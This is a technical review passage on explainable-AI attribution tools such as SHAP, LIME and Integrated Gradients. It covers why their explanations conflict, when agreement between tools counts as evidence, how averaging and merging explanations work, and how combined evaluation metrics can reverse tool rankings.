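The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the models being considered are flexible enough to follow any pattern inside that range and vary freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

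Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip. The rule's worst success rate among rising models and its worst success rate among falling models add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin flip.

Suppose a lender's model predicts risk from income alone. Completeness then requires the attribution of income to equal the model's score for an applicant minus the average score. If two such models both give an applicant on $50,000 a risk of 0.6 and both average 0.5 over all applicants, the attribution is +0.1 in both. Yet near $50,000, risk could rise with income in one model and fall in the other, with differences at other incomes keeping the averages equal. The lender can't tell from the +0.1 which of the two models it has.

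This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't by itself show that attributions mislead about ordinary trained models. To test that, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images. They used each tool to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every tool was comparable to guessing. The gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes because it measures their effect on the output.

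They advise defining the question and then querying the model directly. A lender who wants to know whether a third card would help can run the model on the same applicant with three cards, and doesn't need an attribution.

The theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved limits what a user can infer from one tool's output. It does not directly address conflict between two tools, so Sarpong and Commey summarise it too loosely when they say it shows that no tool can combine a few desirable properties and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. The theorem also depends on how flexible the model is. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common explanations of single predictions are uninformative under weak assumptions about the model, but become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or robust.

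### When the models disagree

The comparisons so far have been between tools explaining the same model. Explanations can also appear to conflict when one tool explains two models that make the same prediction. Both explanations can then be faithful, each to its own model.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the SHAP rankings for every pair of five models on each of 24 datasets. Four were different kinds of tree model, and the fifth was a logistic regression, which is linear. The study used only cases that all five models put in the same class, about 68% of the total.

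| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two tree models | 0.676 |
| A tree model and the logistic regression | 0.415 |

Of all the comparisons, 35.4% fell below 0.5. On a census dataset used to predict income, the main features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation for one tree model, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. An auditor checking for sex discrimination would see a warning only in the logistic regression's main features.

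One reason for the gap is that a linear model can't represent interactions. It gives credit cards the same weight for every applicant, whereas a tree model can count them in favor of some applicants and against others.

But other features of the study probably inflate the gap. The tree models and the logistic regression needed different algorithms for estimating SHAP values, so the tool differed slightly as well as the model. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for both kinds of model on five of the datasets, the correlations were 0.658 and 0.580, a much smaller difference. The models were also only roughly equivalent. Average accuracy was 0.79 for the logistic regression and 0.82 to 0.83 for the tree models, and two models counted as making the same prediction if they chose the same class, even if one gave it a probability of 51% and the other 99%. Explanations can also conflict between models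 of the same type, since pairs of neural networks agreed at just 0.55 in a separate comparison.

Retraining one type of model can be enough to change the ranking when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- *Faithful*: it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
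- *Stable*: it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- *Complete*: it ranks every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

Here, an attribution measures a feature's overall importance, for example by its average absolute SHAP value across all applicants. For the proof, suppose a lender has nearly identical credit scores from two agencies. Training with one random seed produces a model that relies more on agency A's score, and training with another produces one that relies more on agency B's. A complete ranking must put one agency first, say A, and a stable ranking must keep A first for both models. But the second model relies more on B, so the ranking isn't faithful to it.

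The key assumption is that training can produce both models. Caraker and colleagues show that it will if the two features are interchangeable in the data and training is random and favours neither. Each feature then has a 50% chance of ranking first. Real features are seldom perfectly interchangeable, so even odds are an extreme case, but 68% of the 77 public datasets the researchers surveyed had unstable rankings.

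Thackshanaramana seems to have found the opposite, with a rank correlation of exactly 1.000 between tree models trained on the same data with different seeds. This is probably because the test used XGBoost with its default settings, which involve no random sampling, so a new seed can produce the same model. Such stability is no evidence that the ranking is more than an accident of how the software breaks ties.

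The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, gives up completeness. The evaluator trains many models with different seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results over the models. Features whose averages are too close to separate count as tied. The number of models needed to keep the risk of reversing a pair's true order at 5% or less is about

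M = 2.71 × (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the true gap between the two features' average attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough. For the closest pair in a breast cancer dataset the formula gives about 120. In simulations with correlated features, averaging 25 models cut the rate of reversals from between 16% and 19% to below 4%.

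Interchangeable features tie exactly only if each dominates in the same number of the models, which rarely happens. Evaluators therefore need a statistical test for ties, and Caraker and colleagues provide one that compares the gap with its standard error.

Averaging over retrained models also changes what the explanation is about. The result describes what models trained this way tend to rely on, which suits a researcher asking which features carry information about default. It doesn't describe the model that refused a particular applicant. If that model relied on agency A, the refusal notice has to name agency A, even though a retrained model might have relied on B. (Averaging different tools on one model raises separate problems, which the next section covers.)

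An evaluator can usually tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs | Every sign is reversed, or the totals match different changes in output | Rerun both tools on one output |
| Different levels of detail | One list splits a feature that the other keeps whole | Group the features alike and recalculate |
| Different baselines | The gap closes when both tools use the same baseline | Choose the baseline that fits the claim |
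| Different removal rules | The conflict involves correlated features, and one tool credits a feature the model ignores | Use the interventional rule for what the model uses, the conditional rule for what a feature reveals |
| Different neighbourhoods | One tool predicts small changes well, the other large ones | Decide which changes matter, then query the model directly |
| Approximation error | Repeated runs differ, or the gap shrinks with a larger budget | Increase the budget until the results settle |
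| Different division of joint effects | All settings match, and one feature's effect depends on another | Report the joint effect |
| Software error | Tools that should be mathematically identical differ | Find and fix the error |
| Different models | One tool, with the same settings, ranks features differently for each model | Explain the deployed model, or average over retrained models if the question is about the data |

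## Deciding what agreement shows and whether to average

When LIME and SHAP both identify debt as the main reason for a loan refusal, most people would trust that answer more than if it came from only one of them. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the two tools tend to make the same mistakes. This also determines whether averaging the results of several tools gives a better explanation than using one.

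### Why agreement counts as evidence

Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) gives the classic argument for treating agreement as evidence. Wimsatt calls a result robust if several independent methods all lead to it. If each of m independent methods fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ. For example, two independent methods that each fail 20% of the time both fail only 4% of the time.

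Suppose two tools answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether debt raised an applicant's risk score, and each is right 80% of the time whatever the true answer. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. They agree in both cases, or 68% of the time, so when they agree they are right 0.64/0.68 = 94% of the time. If they always err together, they always agree, and they are right 80% of the time, the same as one tool alone.

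Real tools probably fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

probability of being right when they agree = (0.64 + 0.16ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | How often the tools agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

When tools are equally accurate, agreement between two of them is weaker evidence the more often they agree. But using a second tool still helps somewhat if its correlation with the first is below 1. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a philosophy paper about agreement between theoretical models, similarly argues that agreement can raise confidence a little without full independence, but that high confidence requires showing that the result doesn't depend on any of the models' false assumptions.

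The 94% is also an average over agreements on "yes" and agreements on "no". If only two of a model's 20 features matter, a feature that one tool calls important has a 31% chance of being important. When two independent tools both call it important, the chance rises to 64%. This is still far below 94% because most of the features are unimportant, which leaves many that both tools could wrongly call important.

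### Looking for shared error

Wimsatt warns of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly presume that methods are independent. Using tools with different formulas is not enough to prevent it. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* distinguishes independence that comes from using different materials, assumptions or theories from statistical independence, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP weight their samples differently, but both run the model on copies of the applicant's data with some features replaced. If the model behaves erratically on such copies, both tools may be wrong about the same applicants.

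A well-known example from biology shows that a variety of methods can support a false conclusion. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) cites a historical study in which several ways of preparing samples for the electron microscope all showed a structure that biologists now regard as an artefact. Philosophers have disputed the details of the case.

An evaluator can check three likely sources of shared error.

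| What the tools share | How it could mislead them together | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Both measure importance from the same unsuitable reference | Rerun both with another suitable baseline |
| Sampling | Both run the model on the same kinds of unrealistic input | Rerun one using only realistic inputs |
| Training data | Both take averages or replacement values from records that include few people like this applicant | Rerun one with records of similar applicants |

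These checks follow the third of Wimsatt's four steps for analysing robustness, which is to find the conditions the agreement depends on. If both tools stop naming debt when the baseline changes, their agreement reflected the baseline they shared. If they keep naming it, the evaluator has ruled out the shared baseline as the explanation for their agreement, but not other explanations.

Accurate tools tend to agree, so high agreement on a real model does not by itself show that the tools share errors. To measure how often they err together, the evaluator needs a model with a known answer, such as the loan model with a planted column described earlier. Suppose each of two tools is wrong in 20 of 100 planted cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about four cases. If both are wrong in 15, the correlation between their errors is about 0.69, and they are right in 83% of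 the cases where they agree, instead of 94%. This estimate applies to the real model only to the extent that the planted model resembles it.

Someone can also build a model deliberately so that it misleads several tools at once.

### Agreement as a test of quality

Some researchers have judged a new kind of explanation by how closely it matches the output of established tools. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, call this "agreement as evaluation" and argue against it. They trace the practice to Jain and Wallace, who found in 2019 that attention weights ranked words differently from other tools and concluded that the weights do not explain a language model's output.

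Neely and colleagues compared attention with five tools on five text datasets. They used two classifiers, DistilBERT (a small transformer) and a BiLSTM (an older design that reads words in sequence). They trained each classifier three times on each dataset and explained its predictions for 500 texts each time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The ranges below cover the five datasets.

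| Pair | What they have in common | τ on DistilBERT | τ on BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | Grad-SHAP is built on Integrated Gradients | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | Deep-SHAP is built on DeepLIFT | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | Both approximate SHAP values | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | Neither is built on the other | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
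| Attention and each of the five tools | Attention is part of the model, not a separate tool | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.32 |

On DistilBERT, only the tools that share an implementation agreed even moderately. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP barely agreed, although they are supposed to estimate the same thing. This matches Campbell and Fiske's warning that measures can agree because they share a method rather than because they capture the same trait.

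The results also show why agreement is a poor test. On short film reviews, Grad-SHAP's rankings for DistilBERT had a τ of 0.50 with Integrated Gradients and 0.05 with DeepLIFT. An evaluator would find Grad-SHAP acceptable or worthless depending on which established tool served as the standard, and the figures don't show which standard is right. Even if evaluators accepted a single standard, a tool that improved on it would score lower for disagreeing with it.

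Neely and colleagues add that there may be no single correct ranking of words. They also show that τ can be low even when explanations are obviously similar. For one film review, nearly all the tools highlighted the word "technically", but the average τ between them was 0.01. τ counts every pair of words, including unimportant ones whose order may be mostly noise. The low figures therefore probably overstate how much the tools disagree about the words that matter, which is another reason not to measure quality with τ.

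They recommend that people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. The diagnostic tests seem more useful, because a match with intuition shows only that an explanation is plausible.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the model instead of the tools. Their training method minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

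(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two tools

The two tools are simple gradients and Integrated Gradients. The disagreement term combines the correlation between their attributions with the correlation between their rankings. A larger λ puts more weight on agreement.

The method raises agreement, even between tools that were not used in the training. On California housing data, with λ at 0.5, the share of feature pairs that simple gradients and Integrated Gradients put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, only slightly better than chance, to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets tested.

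It is less clear that the explanations got better. Schwarzschild and colleagues considered whether training might have made the tools agree by making their explanations uninformative. To test this, they added random features that could not help the model and counted how often one appeared among the top five features.

| Tool and data | Ordinary training | Training for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, electricity | 11.8% | 9.1% |
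| SmoothGrad, bank marketing | 43.1% | Under 1% |

For the electricity data, choosing five features at random would include a useless one over 98% of the time. The tools were therefore still informative after training, and SmoothGrad improved greatly. But the test shows only that explanations leave out useless features. They could still rank the useful ones wrongly, or all overstate the importance of the same one. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for the attributions and did not test whether people make better judgements with these models.

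Part of the change is in the model itself, which became closer to linear, so the tools' different neighbourhoods mattered less. But this can't fully explain the change, because weight decay, a common technique that discourages large parameters, made the networks similarly close to linear yet hardly improved agreement.

Training a model so that explanation tools agree makes the choice of tool matter less in practice. But this agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness than agreement that arises without being a training target, because the training rewards matching attributions whether or not they are correct. To test whether the explanations improved, an evaluator could plant a known answer in the data, train with and without the agreement term, and compare how often the tools find the answer. As with any retraining, the new model's explanations do not explain the old model's refusals.

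### What to do when the tools conflict

Stegenga's main objection to relying on agreement is that evidence from several methods usually conflicts. Robustness is then "worse than useless", he argues, because using several methods created the conflict. He distinguishes two kinds of conflict. Evidence is inconsistent when one method supports a claim and another supports its opposite. It is incongruous when the methods produce results about different things, so that comparing the results requires further assumptions.

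Many explanation tools seem to conflict because they measure different things. This is why the toy lender's gradient and SHAP gave bankruptcy opposite signs. Two tools would be inconsistent if they gave opposite signs to the same quantity, using the same output, baseline and removal rule.

Stegenga uses influenza to illustrate the difficulty. Doctors' experience and the pattern of outbreaks suggested that the virus spreads by close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested that it can travel through the air. Health authorities had to decide which masks to provide, and British guidance relied on the "balance of evidence" without specifying how to weigh one kind of evidence against another. Averaging conflicting explanations has the same weakness, because it gives an answer without a reason for the weights.

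The alternative is to decide which evidence is most relevant, but Stegenga finds no general rule for doing so. For explanations, a written claim makes this decision much easier, because it rules out attributions that measure something else.

Hey's reply, *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2015), uses cases from clinical research to argue that agreement is still worth aiming for when the evidence conflicts. This fits Wimsatt's fourth step, which is to explain why the methods fail to agree. Evaluators of AI models can do this more easily than epidemiologists, because they can change one setting and rerun the model in minutes. Stegenga's pessimism therefore seems too strong for conflicts caused by baselines or sampling. It's closer to the truth when tools divide a joint effect by different rules, because rerunning the model can't show which division is right.

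### What averaging removes

Averaging is appealing because it turns several conflicting explanations into one. The argument for it is statistical. Suppose m tools estimate the same attribution, and each tool's error consists of a shared bias b and a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the random errors of any two tools.

The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by m². There are m variances, each equal to σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². So

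error variance of the mean = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance with one tool | σ² | σ² |
| Variance with five tools | 0.20σ² | 0.84σ² |
| Typical random error with five tools | 0.45σ | 0.92σ |
| Variance with unlimited tools | 0 | 0.80σ² |

With a correlation of 0.8, averaging five tools reduces the typical random error by only 8%, and the reduction can't exceed about 11% however many tools are added. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias b at any correlation. If an unsuitable baseline makes all five tools overstate the importance of income by 0.10, the average also overstates it by 0.10.

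The formula favours averaging most when the tools are repeated runs of one sampling method. Five runs of KernelSHAP with different seeds estimate the same quantity with separate random errors, so averaging them cuts the random variance to a fifth. (Averaging one tool over retrained models, as DASH does, answers a question about the data instead of one model.)

Averaging the results of different tools is harder to justify, because the tools may not estimate the same quantity. For the toy lender, the mean of the gradient's +0.30 for bankruptcy and SHAP's −0.03 is +0.135, which doesn't correspond to any effect. The tools may also differ in quality. If one tool's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and another's have 3, and the errors are independent, the mean has a variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, while the better tool alone has a variance of 1. Weighting the better tool more heavily would help,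 but the evaluator has to know which tool is better.

### Three ways of merging explanations

Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, propose a weighted average for finding the features that matter most to a model overall. WISCA first rescales each tool's attributions to run from 0 to 1. For tools that explain one case at a time, it then averages over the cases, giving more weight to cases where the model was confident. For a yes-or-no classifier that gives a probability p, the weight is

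1 − 4p(1 − p)

The weight is 0 when p is 0.5, 0.64 when p is 0.9, and 1 when the model is certain. It depends on the case, not the tool, so WISCA discounts uncertain predictions but not unreliable tools. The rescaling can also mislead when attributions are signed. Values of −0.4, 0 and 0.2 become 0, 0.67 and 1, which makes the most influential feature look the least important. A user who wants the size of each influence should take absolute values first.

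Banegas-Luna and colleagues tested WISCA on six synthetic datasets with 10 to 75 features, of which only three or four determined the outcome. They used six types of model and compared WISCA with three kinds of mean, a vote among each tool's top features, and a consensus of ranks. WISCA ranked the right features first on four datasets, and on a fifth it was imperfect but still did best. Voting did as well on the two yes-or-no datasets and slightly better on one other. The geometric and harmonic means did badly, partly because a single attribution of zero can bring a feature's combined score down to zero even when every other tool ranks it highly.

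WISCA's rankings resembled those of whichever single tool suited the dataset best. That is useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which tool to choose, but it doesn't show that merging beats the best tool. Features also counted as correct only if they were in the formula that generated the data, and a badly trained model may not have used those features. Voting did worst on datasets where one type of model had trained poorly, and some of the features counted as its errors may have influenced that model. Banegas-Luna and colleagues say that people still need to validate the merged explanations on real data.

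*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) weights the tools themselves. For each case, it scores LIME, SHAP and Anchor on complexity, stability and faithfulness. (Anchor finds an if-then rule under which the model's prediction rarely changes.) A standard decision-making formula turns the three scores into one weight for each tool, favouring tools close to the best score and far from the worst. Each feature's combined score is the weighted sum of 1/rank² over the three tools.

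Chatterjee and colleagues aimed for a merged ranking that is not the worst on any metric. These are the average ranks for ten German loan applicants, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

| Explanation | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The merged ranking mostly met this aim across five datasets, although it tied for worst on faithfulness on another credit dataset. SHAP was the most stable on every dataset. None of the differences in faithfulness in the table was statistically significant, so these results give little evidence that merging made the explanations more faithful. The comparison also uses the metrics that set the weights, which gives the merged ranking an advantage.

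Its good results on complexity are also hard to interpret. The complexity formula uses only the ranks, and every ranking of 20 features without ties contains the ranks 1 to 20, so all such rankings get the same score. Any difference between two explanations therefore comes from how they treat ties.

The third method merges written explanations. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) has the language model GPT-4o write an explanation of the patterns in a dataset, make predictions from it, and revise it after seeing the errors. Li runs this process several times, starting from paraphrased prompts and hiding a random 20% of the features at each round. A language model then splits the resulting explanations into separate claims, such as "a high balance raises the risk of leaving when the customer is new", and matches claims with the same meaning. The final explanation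 keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

Majority voting, like averaging, depends on independent errors. Suppose each of five explanations has a 20% chance of containing a particular false claim. If the errors are independent, the claim appears in a majority of the explanations about 6% of the time. If the errors always coincide, it does so 20% of the time. Li's argument describes the explanations as independent, but they all come from one language model, given paraphrases of one prompt and the same data. Hiding different features adds some variety, but it cannot correct an error that the language model repeats in every run.

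Li reports that each added explanation improves the results less, until they level off. This would happen if the majority had converged on the truth, but the variance formula also predicts it when errors are correlated. Li's predictions are better evidence. They were more accurate than those of competing methods on three tasks, including predicting which bank customers would leave and predicting clicks on live video. This suggests that the explanations contain real information about the data. It doesn't show that they are faithful to a particular deployed model, because Li defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relationships in the data.

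### When the tools agree on the features but not their order

Pratama and Tseng's lending system rescaled the LIME and SHAP scores, took their simple average, and passed the top four features to the language model that wrote the explanation. Pratama and Tseng then checked whether LIME and SHAP agreed well enough to justify averaging them.

Across the applicants they explained, the two tools shared eight of their top ten features. There were only 17 features, so two random lists of ten would share 5.9 on average. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.51. The order matched less well. The tools shared only one of their top three features, and LIME's first feature, whether the applicant owned their home, was eleventh for SHAP. The agreement of 0.43 mentioned in the first section was τ for the order of the eight shared features, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). With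 only eight features, this result doesn't rule out real agreement on the order, but it is only weak evidence for it.

Pratama and Tseng conclude that averaging rankings with different orders yields a third ranking that is "not the consensus of anything", because its order depends on how the system rescaled the scores. The rule that Chatterjee and colleagues use would not solve this problem. With equal weights for LIME and SHAP, home ownership, which one tool ranks first and the other eleventh, would score (1 + 1/121)/2 = 0.50. A feature that both tools ranked second would score only 0.25, so the merged list would place it below home ownership.

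They suggest merging the sets instead, by reporting the features that both tools include, or that either includes, without ranking them. This keeps what the tools agree on and drops the order, on which they differ. It's a sensible way to summarise a model for a developer, but it doesn't help much with a refusal notice, which has room for perhaps four reasons, because the order determines which four to list.

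A lender who still wants to merge tools can test the merged notice on a model with planted reasons, using applicants whose data didn't help set the weights. If the merged notice lists the planted reasons less often than the best single tool does, the lender should use that tool alone.

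## Combining the scores of several metrics

An evaluator can also leave each tool's explanations unchanged and combine their scores on several metrics, usually to choose a tool for future use. The choice is difficult only when no tool is best on every metric, which is the normal case. For example, if higher is better and tool A scores 0.8 on one metric and 0.5 on another, while tool B scores 0.7 on both, the winner depends on how the evaluator compares the scores.

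| Method | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Report the scores separately | No winner | Readers know what each metric measures and can weigh the scores themselves |
| Set a minimum for each metric, such as 0.6 | B, because A fails on the second metric | The minimum marks a real difference in quality, and anything above it is good enough |
| Drop any tool that another tool beats on every metric | Both stay | Higher is better on each metric, and the gaps are larger than the noise |
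| Average the scores with equal weights | B, by 0.70 to 0.65 | A gain of 0.1 is worth the same on both metrics |
| Average the ranks | A tie | Each step in rank is worth the same, however large the gap in scores |

The weights in an average determine how much of one quality can make up for a lack of another. Here A wins if the first metric gets more than two-thirds of the weight. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposes voting rules for benchmarks, notes that averaging treats all the scores as the same kind of quantity. That assumption is doubtful for faithfulness and complexity, and even for two faithfulness metrics, which can test different claims, as Shanklin and colleagues showed.

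Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, warns that adding scores can hide a severe shortfall on one of them. The tool from the first section that always returns the same attribution might score 1 for robustness, 1 for simplicity and 0 for faithfulness. Its average would be 0.67, higher than that of a tool that scored 0.6 on all three. Multiplying the scores gives the useless tool 0, but it also gives 0 to a good tool that scores 0 on just one metric. Requiring a minimum score for faithfulness solves the problem more directly. A lender could set that minimum clearly above the score the tool's attributions get after they are shuffled.

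Dropping only the tools that another tool beats on every metric requires the fewest assumptions. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), which compares optimization algorithms rather than explanation tools, favours incomplete rankings of this kind and repeats an earlier warning that the choice of rule for merging rankings is "highly subjective". With a long list of metrics, however, this method eliminates almost no tools, because a tool that comes first on just one of 20 metrics stays in.

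### How a third tool can change the winner

Metrics often use different units, so evaluators commonly rescale each one before averaging, so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Chatterjee and colleagues include this step when they describe the standard weighted sum. Rescaling this way can make the result depend on tools that nobody would choose. In both rows below, the third tool is worst on both metrics.

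| Third tool's scores | A after rescaling | B after rescaling | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 1.00 and 0.67 | 0.50 and 1.00 | **0.83** | 0.75 |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 1.00 and 0.33 | 0.86 and 1.00 | 0.67 | **0.93** |

The original scores of A and B don't change between the two rows. Rescaling divides each gap by the difference between the best and worst scores on that metric, and the third tool sets the worst score. In the top row, scores on the first metric span only 0.2, so A's lead of 0.1 becomes 0.5, while B's lead of 0.2 on the second metric becomes 0.33. In the bottom row, A's lead becomes 0.14 and B's becomes 0.67.

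Decision researchers call this rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) credits Belton and Gear with showing that, in a popular method of scoring options, adding an inferior or nearly identical option can reorder the others. According to *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025), some methods even change the order when the evaluator removes a criterion on which all the options are equal.

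Rescaling by the range of the tools' scores can help an evaluator judge how large a gap is. If 30 tools all score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a metric, a gap of 0.1 is probably large. But one bad tool is poor evidence about what counts as a large gap. Fixed bounds avoid this problem. If 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible scores on both metrics, B wins by 0.70 to 0.65 whichever other tools are compared. Infidelity has no upper limit, so the evaluator would have to choose a reference, such as the infidelity of shuffled attributions, and keep it for every comparison.

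Adding a tool that is worst on every metric doesn't change the other tools' mean ranks. But adding one that falls between A and B on a single metric can decide which of them has the better mean rank. If the third tool scores 0.75 on the first metric and 0.1 on the second, A's mean rank is 1.5 and B's is 2. If it scores 0.1 and 0.6, A's mean rank is 2 and B's is 1.5.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found that adding a language model to a benchmark can reverse the order of two others. They averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output on a history test, which put Claude 3 Opus third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every other model but faster than Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found similar reversals in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

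Majority voting, in which the model that wins on more metrics beats the other, can produce a cycle with no overall winner. On a logic test, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. They searched many sets of metrics for them, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often majority votes fail.

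Arrow's theorem explains why no rule based only on rankings is free of such faults. With at least three tools and two metrics, no such rule can meet all these conditions:

- It gives a consistent order for every possible combination of rankings.
- It puts A above B whenever every metric does.
- It doesn't simply follow one metric every time.
- It orders A and B using only how the metrics order those two.

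Mean ranks violate the last condition, and majority voting violates the requirement of a consistent order. The theorem does not apply to averages on a fixed scale, because they use the size of the scores, but these averages are only meaningful if the scores are comparable.

The theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics may produce only some of them. Majority voting works, for example, if the evaluator can place the tools along a line so that each metric ranks tools lower the further they are from its top-ranked tool in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in all 57 subjects for 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. An evaluator can check for the pattern before counting votes.

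### What LATEC found

The most detailed study of these problems for explanation tools is a benchmark called LATEC. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used it to score 17 tools with 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity. They used images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (objects represented as points in space), with three datasets and three network designs for each kind of data. Some tools work only on certain networks or kinds of data, which left 7,560 combinations of tool, metric, dataset and network. They scored 50 explanations for each combination, which produced 378,000 scores.

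Klein and colleagues measured agreement between metrics by checking whether the metrics for one quality gave a tool similar ranks. If metrics ranked 17 tools at random, a tool's ranks would have a standard deviation of about 4.9. For every dataset and network, they used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers, to see whether the actual ranks varied significantly less than random ones. At the significance level they chose, random ranks would count as agreement about 10% of the time.

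On images, the ranks of KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients (a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines) and DeepLIFT SHAP passed in a large majority of cases. The ranks of four other tools, including DeepLIFT and Occlusion (which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes), passed in only about 27% of cases. The amount of disagreement depended much more on the tool than on the dataset or network. A test on three to eleven ranks can easily miss moderate agreement, so a failed test doesn't show that the metrics are no better than random.

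Even when metrics agree about a tool, it may have been tested with unsuitable settings. The faithfulness metrics mostly agreed that LIME and KernelSHAP were poor on images, and Klein and colleagues advise against using these tools on such complex data. But in their benchmark, LATEC, they ran both tools with only ten samples per image, after dividing each image into patches 16 pixels square. An image 224 pixels square has 196 patches, and ten samples are far too few to estimate the importance of each. The metrics may have been right about these explanations, but the results are little evidence of how well either tool works with a normal number of samples.

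Klein and colleagues object to the usual practice of rescaling a few metrics and reporting the average. They propose this procedure instead:

1. Put the scores on a common scale and take each tool's median for every metric, dataset and network.
2. Average the medians over the datasets and networks for one kind of data.
3. Rank the tools on each metric.
4. For each quality, report the mean, median and standard deviation of a tool's ranks beside the individual ranks.

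Medians limit the effect of a few extreme explanations, and ranks stop a metric with huge values from dominating. Adding a tool can still affect the result, because the common scale in step 1 comes from the scores themselves. The standard deviation is the most useful addition. LRP Attention, a tool for transformers, came first on three faithfulness metrics for images and 16th or 17th on three others. Its mean rank was 7.5, with a standard deviation of 6.0. Gradient × input had a similar mean rank of 7.1, but a standard deviation of 3.9. Someone who saw only the means would think LRP Attention was dependable and slightly above average.

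### Why the metrics conflict

One reason metrics rank tools differently is that a metric can resemble the tool it is scoring. Occlusion covers square regions of an image, and a metric called Region Perturbation also replaces whole patches. Occlusion came third on that metric but 16th, 12th and 15th on three metrics that work with individual pixels. An evaluator who used only Region Perturbation would reward Occlusion partly for working the same way as the metric.

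The three metrics that insert or remove pixels gave similar rankings to one another, as did two that correlate attributions with changes in the model's output. Metrics designed to correct faults in these gave different rankings. ROAD, for instance, fills each removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours so that the altered image looks less unnatural. Its rankings were negatively correlated with those of the pixel-removal metrics. If the correction works, the metric that disagrees with the majority is the better one, and averaging it with the others mostly discards the improvement.

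The three complexity metrics gave the tools nearly the same ranks. On the 3D scans, the standard deviation of a tool's complexity ranks was about 0.5, compared with over 3 for faithfulness. Klein and colleagues found this suspicious, because Grad-CAM and similar tools scored as complex even though their heatmaps usually show one compact region. All three metrics ignore the pixels' positions. One measures how unequal the attributions are, another their entropy, and the third how many exceed a threshold. A heatmap that highlights 500 neighbouring pixels therefore gets the same score as one that scatters the same 500 values across the image. Klein and colleagues recommend developing new complexity metrics or returning to user studies.

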